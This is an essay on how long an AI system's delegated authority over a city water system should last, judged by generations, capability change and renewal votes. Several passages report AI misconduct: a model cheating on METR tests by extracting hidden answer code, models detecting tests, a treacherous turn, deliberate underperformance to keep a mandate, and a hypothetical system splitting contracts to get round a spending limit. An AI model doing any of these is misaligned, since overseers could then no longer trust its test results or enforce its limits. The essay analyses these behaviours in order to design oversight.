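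He was mainly worried about debt. In one of his examples, Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoese lenders, pays nothing for 19 years, and promises 12⅝% a year for ever after. If money normally earns 5%, the lenders lose nothing by waiting, because the debt grows to about 2.53 times the original loan over 19 years (1.05¹⁹), and 5% of that is about 12.6% of the original loan. The borrowers "eat, drink, and be merry", and their children pay. A supplier could offer the council a similar deal, in which an AI system is free until 2046 and the city then owes a high fee it can't cancel. An expiry date on the system's authority would prevent this only if it also applied to the contract for the fee.

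### Madison's reply

In his reply of 4 February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison accepted that the idea was a great one but raised several objections, three of which matter here.

One is that the dead leave benefits as well as debts. The living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state, and if they enjoy improvements that earlier people made, they owe something in return. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit later generations as well as the living. Others mainly benefit posterity, and Madison thought the United States' debt might be one of these. Nineteen years may be too short to repay either kind.

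This is right about debts, but it doesn't justify keeping an authority in force. If the council of 2027 borrows to build a reservoir, the residents of 2050 should help pay for it, but they don't have to let the same AI system decide who gets the water. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* presents the US Constitution as an improvement for which the living owe a debt to the dead. That may work for a constitution, where obeying the rules is arguably the only way to keep the benefit, but a city can replace the AI system and keep the reservoir.

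Madison next objected that expiry would cause instability. If all laws expired together, property rights would expire too unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. Land would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to restore the old rules would fight those who wanted new ones. If the government itself had to be renewed, there might also be a period with nobody in charge.

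This seems decisive for property law in general. It is less serious for a single mandate, since nobody's ownership of a house depends on who schedules the pumps. The danger of a gap still applies, because a city can't go without water while its council argues. Jefferson's measure makes that danger worse if officials count real deaths, since nobody would know in advance when the mandate would end.

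Madison's third objection goes deepest. He thought a majority had no natural right to bind a minority, so people must have agreed to majority rule. Those born later can only have agreed tacitly, by not objecting. Without tacit consent, each person who came of age would be free of every existing law until they expressly accepted it. Jefferson's argument relies on majority rule, so he can't reject tacit consent without also giving up his nineteen-year limit.

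The halfway point is a convenient convention rather than a natural limit. By the end of the first year, some adults are living under a law they had no part in making, and a strict version of Jefferson's principle would free them at once.

But tacit consent is weak evidence for the water system. Silence counts as consent only if people know what they are accepting and have a practical way to refuse. Most adults know that their country has a constitution, but far fewer will know in 2045 that a 2027 council resolution lets an AI system rank their district in a shortage. Even Madison, who defended tacit consent, said he wanted Jefferson's principle to be a "salutary curb on the living generation" when that generation put unfair burdens on its successors.

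Modern philosophers have taken up both sides. Michael Otsuka, in *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), argues that each generation should leave behind unowned resources at least as valuable as those it took, which is close to Jefferson's first premise. Axel Gosseries, in *The Intergenerational Case for Constitutional Rigidity* (2014), considers how rules that are hard to change might serve later generations. Such rules can protect people who are too young to vote, or not yet born, from those who can vote now. This gives the council a reason to treat powers and limits differently. The system's power to choose which district loses water should expire, but a ban on cutting off the hospital should remain in force.

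### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, puts the life expectancy of national constitutions since 1789 at nineteen years, which happens to be Jefferson's number.

This match is a coincidence and doesn't confirm Jefferson's argument. His figure came from eighteenth-century mortality, but constitutions end when somebody replaces or suspends them, often in a political crisis, and the deaths of the people who adopted them have no automatic effect. The average also covers a wide range, from constitutions that lasted a year or two to the American one, which has lasted more than two centuries.

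Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, went into more detail and involved more of the public. An easily amended mandate would probably also last longer, since the council could fix a problem without ending the whole arrangement. That is welcome if the amendments are real decisions, but a mandate's long life is then poor evidence that anyone has reconsidered whether the system should have the authority.

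### The sum with longer lives

Jefferson's method works with any death rate. In a simple model, the adults are spread evenly between 18 and an age *L* at which everybody dies. After *t* years, everyone who was older than *L* − *t* is dead, which is a share of *t* ÷ (*L* − 18). Half are dead when

*t* = (*L* − 18) ÷ 2.

We can check the model against Jefferson's figures. He took adulthood to start at 21 and last 34 years on average, so everyone would die at 55. The model gives (55 − 21) ÷ 2 = 17 years, not far from the 18 years and 8 months in Buffon's table.

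| Age at death (*L*) | A quarter of today's adults dead | Half dead | All dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 15.5 years | 31 years | 62 years |
| 100 | 20.5 years | 41 years | 82 years |
| 150 | 33 years | 66 years | 132 years |
| 1,000 | 245.5 years | 491 years | 982 years |

Real people die at many different ages, so a more realistic calculation uses a life table, which gives the chance of surviving to each age. In a stable population, half of today's adults will be dead after the median adult age minus 18 years. At recent American death rates, an 18-year-old can expect roughly 61 more years. About 95% of 18-year-olds reach 49, and a 49-year-old can expect about 32 more years. People over 49 therefore make up (0.95 × 32) ÷ 61, or about half, of all adults. That puts the median adult age at about 49 and the period at 49 − 18 = 31 years, the same as in the simple model.

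The nineteen years have become thirty-one because people live longer, but longer lives don't make it safer for a water system to follow an old instruction. In the thirty-one years before 2027, the internet went from a novelty to something the city can't work without. Thirty-one years might work as a maximum for any mandate, but it is far too long for the decisions that do the most harm when they go wrong.

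Migration shortens the period a good deal. Suppose 3% of the original adults also move away each year. With *L* = 80, the share still living in the city after 14 years is (1 − 14/62) × 0.97¹⁴, or about 51%. Half will have gone soon after that.

Newcomers matter too if the council compares the surviving grantors with the present electorate. In a city where nobody leaves but the adult population grows by 2% a year, the original adults become a minority after about 18 years, although 71% of them are still alive. This comparison is closer to the worry behind the measure because it shows what share of the people now living under the mandate were there when it began. A fast-growing suburb would reconsider its mandate long before a town where nobody moves in, which seems right.

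Tracking these people would require a register of 60,000 adults, with every death and change of address, which would be expensive and intrusive. Jefferson avoided this by using a table to estimate the period and then fixing it at nineteen years. The council could do the same with local figures and set a date that anyone can read, instead of keeping a count.

### Counting councillors

Councillors are much easier to count because there are twelve of them, their names are in the minutes, and newspapers report when they lose their seats. They also knew the most about the grant when they voted for it.

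The result depends on how often members keep their seats. Suppose the whole council faces election every four years and two thirds of the remaining original members keep their seats each time. Of the original twelve, about eight are left after the first election and five after the second, so the mandate ends after eight years. If 90% keep their seats each time, the share left after seven elections is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the mandate lasts 28 years.

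This is a serious flaw because the mandate lasts longest where the same people stay in power, and they are the least likely to admit that their decision was a mistake. It ends soonest in a city with competitive elections, where voters can already remove councillors who ignore the water supply. A council that uses this measure would also need to cap the mandate at a maximum number of years, to cover safe seats.

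But if a landslide unseats seven councillors in one night, the mandate ends before anyone has arranged for operators to run the pumps. The grant could let the authority continue for six months after the threshold is reached, which gives the new members time to decide and the operators time to prepare. It should also specify that a councillor who loses a seat and later wins it back still counts as gone. Otherwise the count of departures could fall, and a mandate that had ended might appear to revive.

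### Principals who do not die

Companies and states can exist indefinitely. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority normally ends when a corporate principal ceases to exist or starts winding up. A mandate from a company could therefore last as long as the company, even if every director, employee and shareholder had changed several times.

The directors who approved the mandate are a better group to count than the shareholders, because shares in a large company can change hands within seconds. If a board of nine replaces three of those directors a year, six have gone after two years, and a mandate that expires when half of them have left has ended. The same method works for a government department if the grant names the officials who made the decision. If it names only their posts, the method counts no turnover, because a post remains when its holder leaves.

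Much longer lives would weaken the measure even for individuals. The table's figure of 491 years for people who die at 1,000 assumes a population already spread evenly up to that age. If today's adults, aged 18 to 80, all lived to 1,000, nobody would die of old age for 920 years. The median adult is 49 in the simple model, so half would be dead after 1,000 − 49 = 951 years.

This result is less obviously bad. The grantors would still be alive and could change their minds, so the dead would not be binding the living. Their successors would still have a complaint, though. If people died at 1,000 and the population were stable, only about 5% of adults would be newcomers after fifty years. The other 95% could keep outvoting them for centuries, and might have grown used to an arrangement that the newcomers would never have chosen.

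Digital minds that count as principals, a more speculative case, could be copied as well as live indefinitely. Suppose a mandate has 100 grantors, 60 human and 40 digital, and ends when half have gone. It would be over by the time all 60 humans had died. But if each digital grantor had made nine copies of itself and every copy counted, there would be 60 + 400 = 460 grantors, of whom only 13% had died, and the mandate would continue.

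Closing the list of grantors on the day of the grant, with one entry for each grantor however many copies exist, prevents that. It doesn't define when a digital grantor counts as gone. If deleting one copy is enough, a grantor could make the mandate end sooner by deleting itself and then restoring a backup. If every copy has to be deleted, a single stored file keeps the grantor on the list indefinitely. A mandate with 51 digital grantors out of 100 might then never reach its threshold, and the principals would need a fixed date to be sure that it ended.

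## A change in the AI system's capability

Under a capability measure, the mandate ends when the AI delegate has changed by a stated amount, whoever is still on the council. In 2031, all twelve councillors who approved the water system's mandate might still hold their seats and remember exactly why they voted for it. But the supplier might have changed the model several times by then, and the latest one might do work that the 2027 model couldn't.

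The argument for this measure has three premises:

1. The council granted the authority after assessing one system, with known abilities and known faults.
2. A much more capable system is not the system the council assessed.
3. Authority that rests on an assessment should last only while the assessment still describes the holder.

If all three are true, a large rise in capability should end the authority until somebody makes a new assessment.

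The first premise is true only of careful councils. A city that bought the system after a sales presentation has no record to compare a later model with, so measuring a change in capability requires keeping test results from the start.

People will probably object most to the third premise, because nobody dismisses a human manager for getting better at her job. But a manager improves slowly, in front of colleagues who know her, and the limits on her powers were written for people like her. The limits on the water system may depend on what the 2027 model couldn't do. Suppose the council lets the system sign repair contracts of up to $50,000. The 2027 model fills in standard orders, but a later model might split a $400,000 job into eight $50,000 contracts. Councillors never banned this because the system they assessed would not have come up with it, so the same limit would permit much more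 under the later model.

The same reasoning also applies when a supplier switches to a weaker model to save money. The council did not assess that model either, and it may be worse at deciding which district loses water.

### Three things to measure

The council could measure the system's capability, the gap between the system and its overseers, or how well the overseers can check its work. One of these can rise while another falls, as in the invented figures below.

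| | 2027 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| System's score on a planning test | 60 | 90 |
| Operators' score, using their own software | 50 | 80 |
| Gap | 10 | 10 |
| Planted errors the operators catch, out of 20 | 18 | 9 |

The system's capability has risen by half, and the operators have better software too, so the gap hasn't changed. Yet the operators now miss most of the planted errors, perhaps because the system writes two hundred plans a day instead of twenty and they only have time to skim.

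A system could also be far better than any operator at planning while its plans remain easy to check, because a simulator shows within a minute whether every district keeps its water pressure. The operators' ability to check the work is therefore closest to what the council needs to know, but most existing rules rely on measurements of the system instead.

### Rules that respond to change

The clearest numerical trigger comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in which the company set out when it would test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two things was enough:

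- a fourfold increase in "effective compute" on automated tests in risky subjects
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements since the last assessment

Effective compute measures a performance gain by the extra training computation that would have produced it. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training computation, even if the gain came from better algorithms. Anthropic had no metric for the other improvements, so it counted the six months on the calendar, which meant that even this capability trigger relied partly on a date.

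The interval between tests was three months until October 2024. Anthropic reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, since a hurried test can miss abilities, but the change also shows how easily whoever runs the tests can relax the schedule.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It rewrote the policy the same month, keeping a regular schedule but dropping the fourfold figure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more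 capable" than those it has already analysed, but doesn't quantify that phrase. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the extra transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Both versions govern a developer's testing and safeguards but don't affect how long a customer's system may hold authority, so the council's mandate could continue through any number of these assessments.

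Article 43 of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires a new conformity assessment, a fresh check against the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The Act sets no numerical threshold for such a modification. *Recital 128*, reproduced by the European Commission, explains that a system counts as new if a change, such as a new software architecture, may affect its compliance, or if its intended purpose changes. Changes that a system learns in use don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and the original assessment covered them.

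This trigger concerns compliance and purpose, so it could miss the changes in capability that the council's argument is about. A model that can split contracts to avoid a spending limit might still meet every requirement and serve the same purpose. The rule can also apply partway through a four- or five-year certificate, so it supplements a time limit without setting one.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. One approach compares the two models' abilities or their individual answers, and another uses proxies from the modification process. Comparing individual answers can reveal a change that doesn't show up in overall scores. Suppose the old and new water systems each get 90 out of 100 shortage exercises right and have no errors in common. Their scores are the same, but ten decisions have changed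 from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

In the United States, a maker of AI medical devices can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and then make the changes approved in the plan without applying again (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The plan should describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

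A plan for the water system could let the supplier retrain the leak detector each spring if the new version finds at least as many of 500 past leaks as the old one. A version that also negotiates electricity contracts would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment. The plan determines which changes need new permission but doesn't limit how long the original permission lasts, so a supplier that stays within it could keep its authority indefinitely.

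### How long a fourfold increase takes

Suppose the council ends the mandate when the system becomes four times as capable as the one it assessed. The council then needs a unit of capability, and the best-known candidate is the "50% time horizon", introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Kwa et al., 2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

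A fourfold increase is two doublings, so it takes twice the doubling time. METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated about seven months, for which the table uses 207 days.

| Doubling time | Time for a fourfold increase | Complete fourfold increases in ten years |
|---|---|---|
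| 89 days | 177 days | 20 |
| 4 months | 8 months | 15 |
| 207 days | 414 days | 8 |

(The first row uses METR's unrounded figure of 88.6 days.)

A grant that uses only the phrase "four times as capable" has no definite meaning, because four times the time horizon is not the same as four times the effective compute. In one illustration, Anthropic imagines effective compute growing ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take log 4 ÷ log 9 = 0.63 years, or about 230 days. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, and the fourfold increase would take 115 days.

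These periods describe the best models available, but the city's system improves only when the supplier changes something. If the supplier installs the best new model every January and the 207-day pace holds, each model will have about 3.4 times the horizon of the one before. A trigger that compares each model with its predecessor would never fire, even though the fifth replacement would have about 450 times the horizon of the system the council assessed. A trigger that always compares the current model with the assessed system would fire at the second replacement, when the horizon reaches about 11.5 times the original. Anthropic's older policy avoided this mistake by comparing each model with the last one that had a full assessment.

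Reassessment takes time too. Under the older policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month. If testing and a council vote together take 60 days, the council would spend about a third of its time reassessing the system at the 177-day pace and a seventh at the 414-day pace. The mandate should keep the old model in charge of the pumps until the council has assessed the new one, rather than leave them without a controller for 60 days. This requires a supplier that will keep the old model available. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which would leave no room for delay.

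### When the number depends on who is counting

The timing works only if somebody can tell when a model has become four times as capable. METR (2026) had trouble with this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts.

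In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. Suppose the council had assessed that model and the supplier then switched to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | Compared with the assessed model | Fourfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 2.1 times | Mandate continues |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 times | Mandate ends |
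| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Over 50 times | Mandate ends |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the 11.3-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which is consistent with anything from no improvement to more than a sevenfold one.

METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for testing whether a model can write software, because an answer obtained by cheating doesn't show that. The method suits the council less well, because the council wants to know whether the limits it wrote still hold. A model that is good at getting round the rules of a test may also be good at getting round a $50,000 contract limit, but counting its cheating as failure would lower its score and so help keep its mandate in force.

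Time horizon measurements are uncertain for reasons besides cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a thirteenfold range, so a fourfold change could easily fall within it. METR warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and for most of those METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it. Given the 16-hour limit, a trigger set at a fourfold increase can be checked reliably only if the assessed system had a horizon of four hours or less, and Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that.

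The test can also change. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 56 to 60. GPT-5's horizon was about 2.5 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on the old tasks and about 3.6 times as long on the new ones. A council whose trigger was a threefold increase would have got opposite results from the two versions, although neither model had changed. The grant would have to name the version of the test, and within a year or two models might become too capable for that version to measure.

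METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that such benchmarks greatly overstate what models do in messy research work. He may be right about research, but that doesn't show whether a fourfold rise on METR's tasks would mean a large or a small change in how a system runs pumps. To find out, the council would need tests based on its own network.

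A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If the water system can tell a simulated drought from a real one, its record in simulations is weak evidence of how it would act in a real drought.

Somebody also has to declare that a threshold has been reached, and a recent case shows how difficult that can be. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which roughly means that capabilities advance at twice the earlier rate and that AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and published its conclusions in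 November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Under the policy, however, Anthropic decides whether it has been crossed. Declaring it crossed creates extra work for a company, which must then get an outside review of any risk report it has heavily redacted. METR had eleven weeks of access to the company's data, which a city council is unlikely to get from its supplier.

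The council can deal with some of this uncertainty by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's older policy, the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol's three figures, that default would end the mandate. It would also end the mandate if nobody ran the test, provided that the grant set a deadline for the results. But while the top models are beyond the range of the available tests, almost every switch to a new top model would end the mandate, whether the improvement was large or small.

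### Testing the people who check

The council can test its operators without METR's help. Each quarter, an engineer from outside the control room could plant one error, such as a valve left shut, in each of 20 of the system's plans and count how many the operators catch before anyone carries out the plans. Suppose the operators caught about 90% of such errors when the council granted the mandate. The mandate could suspend the system's authority over new decisions if they later catch fewer than 15 of the 20 (75%).

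| Share of errors the operators really catch | Chance of catching fewer than 15 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 98% |

The test almost always detects a fall to 50% but misses a fall to 70% about two times in five. False alarms are rare in any one quarter, but the chance of at least one in ten years, or forty tests, is about 36%. A second test in the same week would identify most false alarms before the council suspended anything.

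This measure also detects problems that a test of the model would miss. If the experienced operators retire and their replacements have never run the pumps by hand, the catch rate may fall even though the model has not changed.

The exercise is limited because an engineer can plant only errors that an engineer can think of. A much more capable system might make subtler mistakes, or hide something that nobody would look for. If the operators check plans with a tool from the same supplier, the exercise mostly tests the tool. A bad result is stronger evidence than a good one, because operators who miss simple errors will almost certainly miss difficult ones.

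### Authority that grows with trust

Anthropic has also proposed something close to the opposite of ending an AI system's authority when the system improves. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and character it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. It considers irrevocable grants of high-stakes power a much larger step and wants to avoid them for now.

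On this approach, four good years might raise the water system's contract limit from $50,000 to $200,000. This is compatible with a capability trigger, because capability and trustworthiness are different qualities. A new model could be far more capable than the old one and have no record.

The main objection to relying on such a record is that an AI system with bad aims might behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stop once it is strong enough to resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). If such a turn is possible, good behaviour before a large rise in capability reveals little about behaviour afterwards.

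METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because those models might have learned to hide their faults. A clean record alone doesn't distinguish a trustworthy system from one that is good at concealment.

Anthropic concedes in its constitution that caution also has a downside. If a system does have good values, holding it back prevents some of the good it could do.

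For rare decisions, even an honest record takes a long time to build. Suppose the city has three serious shortages a year and the system handles all thirty correctly over a decade. A system that made a serious mistake in 10% of shortages would have only a 4% chance of doing this (0.9³⁰), so the council can reasonably rule out a failure rate that high. But a system that failed in 5% would have a 21% chance, and by then the supplier would have replaced the model that handled the early shortages. By contrast, the system might correct thousands of water bills a month, and staff can check a sample within days. Expanding the system's authority as trust grows therefore suits billing, but it gives the council little reason to hand over more of the decision about who loses water.

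If the council does widen the mandate, it should make a specific decision to do so. A clause that automatically raises the contract limit after a year with no reported problems would reward hiding problems as well as good work.

### Improvements that nobody reports

If a mandate expires when the system improves, the supplier has a reason not to improve it, or not to admit that it has. Suppose an update lets the model recognise a faulty chlorine sensor, which makes the water safer but also makes the system more capable. If installing the update could end the mandate, the supplier may hold it back until the next scheduled assessment, leaving the city to rely on bad readings for months. Exempting "safety improvements" would encourage the supplier to label every update a safety improvement. An FDA-style plan is better because the council agrees in advance which changes count and how the supplier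 must test them.

A supplier may also hide an improvement to avoid losing money. If it earns $100,000 a month and a reassessment suspends payment for two months, reporting the improvement costs it $200,000. If the council would discover a hidden improvement only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed $200,000 ÷ 0.25 = $800,000 to deter concealment. That is two thirds of a year's fees, and a council that depends on the supplier may be reluctant to impose it. A cheaper solution is to keep paying the fee while the old version runs the pumps and the council assesses the new one, so that the supplier loses much less by reporting the improvement.

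Test scores create a similar problem. Developers usually want high scores, so evaluators look for models that cheat to do better. But if a high score would end the system's mandate, the supplier, or possibly the system itself, would benefit from a low one. Deliberate failure is also harder to spot than cheating, because a deliberate mistake can look like any other mistake, while a stolen answer may leave a trace in the logs. Under its older policy, Anthropic addressed part of this by testing models without the safety training that might hide their abilities, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. The council would have to write similar access into its contract and pay someone who knows how to use it.

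A simpler trigger would be the installation of a new model, whatever the model scores. The supplier can disguise an ability more easily than an installation, provided that the contract bans model names that switch automatically to the latest version and lets an outside engineer inspect the records. Small fixes could go through the agreed plan. With a new model every January, this trigger would mean nine reassessments during a ten-year mandate, some for models hardly any better than the last.

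## Renewal by vote

Each of those nine reassessments would end with somebody deciding whether the system keeps its authority. A renewal rule makes the length of the mandate depend on that decision. The mandate lapses on a set date unless the principals vote to continue it, so it ends if they vote no, fail to agree or forget to vote.

The council can already withdraw the mandate at any meeting, so it may not be obvious what a scheduled vote adds.

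### Why a power to repeal is not enough

Jefferson considered this objection in 1789, when he argued that laws should expire after nineteen years. The power to repeal a law at any time might seem to leave people as free as an end date would. Jefferson answered that this would be true only if the majority could always get its way without obstruction, which no government allows. The people can't assemble themselves, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. He concluded that a law with an end date is far easier to control than one that must be repealed.

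Suppose a motion needs seven votes on the council of twelve. Five members want to end the water system's mandate, five want to keep it, and two abstain. Neither side can pass a motion, so the mandate continues if ending it takes a repeal, but ends if keeping it takes a renewal.

Madison pointed out that the same obstacles block renewals. Suppose a motion must pass an agenda committee, a budget committee and the full council, and has a 70% chance at each stage even when most councillors support it. It then succeeds about 34% of the time (0.7³). So a majority usually fails, whether it is trying to end the mandate under a repeal rule or keep it under a renewal rule.

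A renewal rule therefore makes accidental continuation less likely and accidental lapse more likely. For property law, Madison had good reason to fear a lapse more. For the water system, if the city still has human operators, a lapse means some expensive months of relying on them while the council votes again, whereas an accidental continuation may become harder to correct every year.

### Terms of a renewal rule

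The grant has to specify who votes on renewal. Councillors can read a technical report and question an engineer, but residents are the ones who lose water. The council could renew the routine powers itself and ask residents to vote on the power to rank districts in a shortage.

The grant also has to set how often the council votes on renewal. With a vote every four years, a few months after each election, every new council would decide once. With monthly votes, renewal would soon become a formality.

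"A majority" is ambiguous unless the grant defines the total it is measured against. In 1996 Hawaii asked voters whether to hold a state constitutional convention. About 164,000 voted yes and 160,000 no, but 45,000 left the question blank. The state's supreme court included the blanks in the total, which reduced the yes share to 44%, so the proposal failed. On the twelve-member council, if seven members make a quorum and a majority of those present is enough, four members could renew the mandate. Requiring seven yes votes regardless of attendance would make every absence count against renewal.

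The voters need evidence that someone other than the delegate has checked. In Texas, where legislators periodically vote on whether to keep most state agencies, the agency first evaluates itself. Then the staff of a separate commission investigate and publish a report, and the public can comment at a hearing before the vote. The water system's reviewers should also ask whether old safety tests still apply. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that existing permission systems mostly base authority on policy, the task or the user's intent, and not on whether the evidence supporting that authority still holds.

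The grant must specify what happens if nobody votes. A bill in the Texas Legislature quotes a clause that abolishes the state's prison department on a stated date "unless continued in existence". The bill would have postponed the decision by changing the year from 2025 to 2027. Under Texas law, an abolished agency has up to a year to wind up its business, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2026).

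A deadline also gives power to anyone who can block the vote. The Texas Comptroller reports that in 2009 the bill to continue the state's transport department failed, and legislators had to hold a short special session to save it. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was about to expire, and the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, used that as leverage to get a special session on unrelated bills. A councillor could similarly threaten the water supply by blocking renewal until the city agrees to a new sports centre. The city can reduce that leverage by having operators ready to take over, and by requiring a separate vote on the mandate.

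### Renewal rates

Texas law sets a date on which an agency will end unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another twelve years (Sunset Advisory Commission, *Report to the 89th Legislature*, 2025). According to the commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the state has carried out 603 sunset reviews since 1977. It abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or merged.

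About 7% of reviews therefore led to outright abolition. The figure is rough because some of the bodies reviewed cannot be abolished. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) lists one, the Angelina and Neches River Authority.

Fourteen American states automatically ask voters every ten, sixteen or twenty years whether to hold a constitutional convention. Between 1985 and 2024, none of these votes led to a convention. In New York in 2017, about 83% voted no. The constitution stays in force whatever the result, so this is not strictly a renewal rule.

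In retention elections, a judge runs without an opponent and voters choose only whether the judge stays. The political scientist Larry Aspin counted 6,306 of these elections held in ten states between 1964 and 2006. Voters removed the judge in 56 of them, or about 0.9%.

| Vote | If the proposal fails | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Texas sunset bill | The agency ends | 42 outright abolitions in 603 reviews |
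| Convention question | The constitution continues | No conventions from questions asked between 1985 and 2024 |
| Judicial retention | The judge leaves office | 56 removals in 6,306 elections |

Voters nearly always keep the existing arrangement, even though that means voting yes on a judge and no on a convention, so they are evidently not just ticking "yes". They may be satisfied with what they have or keeping it out of habit.

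The Texas reviews lead to real changes. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025) counts 100 statutory provisions and 106 management directives from one round, and puts the savings, by the commission's own estimate, at more than $135 million over five years. Legislators who were renewing agencies without thinking would not have rewritten so many rules. In the same round they renewed the prison department for twelve years, and no doubt would have done so whatever the review found, because Texas was not going to close its prisons. The abolition date forces legislators to pass a bill, which they can also use to make changes.

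Voters in retention elections seem to keep judges largely out of habit. Most know little about the judges on their ballot, and judges tend to lose only after an organised campaign. California voters removed three supreme court justices in 1986, mainly over the death penalty, and Iowa voters removed three in 2010 after their court legalised same-sex marriage. A judge who works slowly or reasons badly seldom attracts such a campaign, so a high retention rate is weak evidence of good work.

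The wording of a ballot question can affect the result when voters have no settled view. In 1970, Alaska's ballot introduced the question of whether to hold a constitutional convention with the phrase "As required by the Constitution", and the yes side won by a few hundred votes. The state's supreme court ruled that the phrase was misleading, since the constitution required the state to ask the question but not to hold a convention. Voters rejected the proposal by about two to one in 1972, when the ballot was plainly worded. Opinion may have changed in two years, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

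High renewal rates matter less for judges than for AI systems because judges get old. At Aspin's rate, voters remove one judge in every 113 elections. An AI delegate that faced the same odds every six years would keep its authority for about 675 years on average. Even at the Texas rate, with a vote every twelve years, the average would be about 172 years, longer than England's perpetuity period.

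### A lease with nine options

A contract can allow renewal without the principal's consent. In 1983 the owner of a walk-up on Bleecker Street in New York leased its first-floor commercial space for 14 years. The tenant had nine options to renew for ten years each, and the owner had no right to refuse. If the tenant used them all, the lease would last 14 + (9 × 10) = 104 years.

The lease also provided that if the tenant didn't renew and the owner didn't send a notice, the option would stay open and the tenant would stay on from month to month. The first term ended in August 1997, and this arrangement continued until the owner sued in December 2007. During those years, the tenant could leave on a month's notice, but the owner could only start a 60-day period in which the tenant chose between leaving and renewing for another ten years.

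The owner argued that the perpetuities rule made the options void. New York's highest court disagreed in a 2011 opinion. Five judges held that the rule doesn't cover options to renew leases, because such options can't take ownership away from the landlord and they encourage the tenant to use the property well. Judge Read reached the same result on the narrower ground that these options were part of the lease and ended with it.

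Judge Graffeo dissented. She thought the lease had expired in 1997, and that an owner who may have to take a tenant back at an old price has little reason to improve the building. Similarly, if the supplier could reclaim the pumps at any time, the city council would have little reason to train operators.

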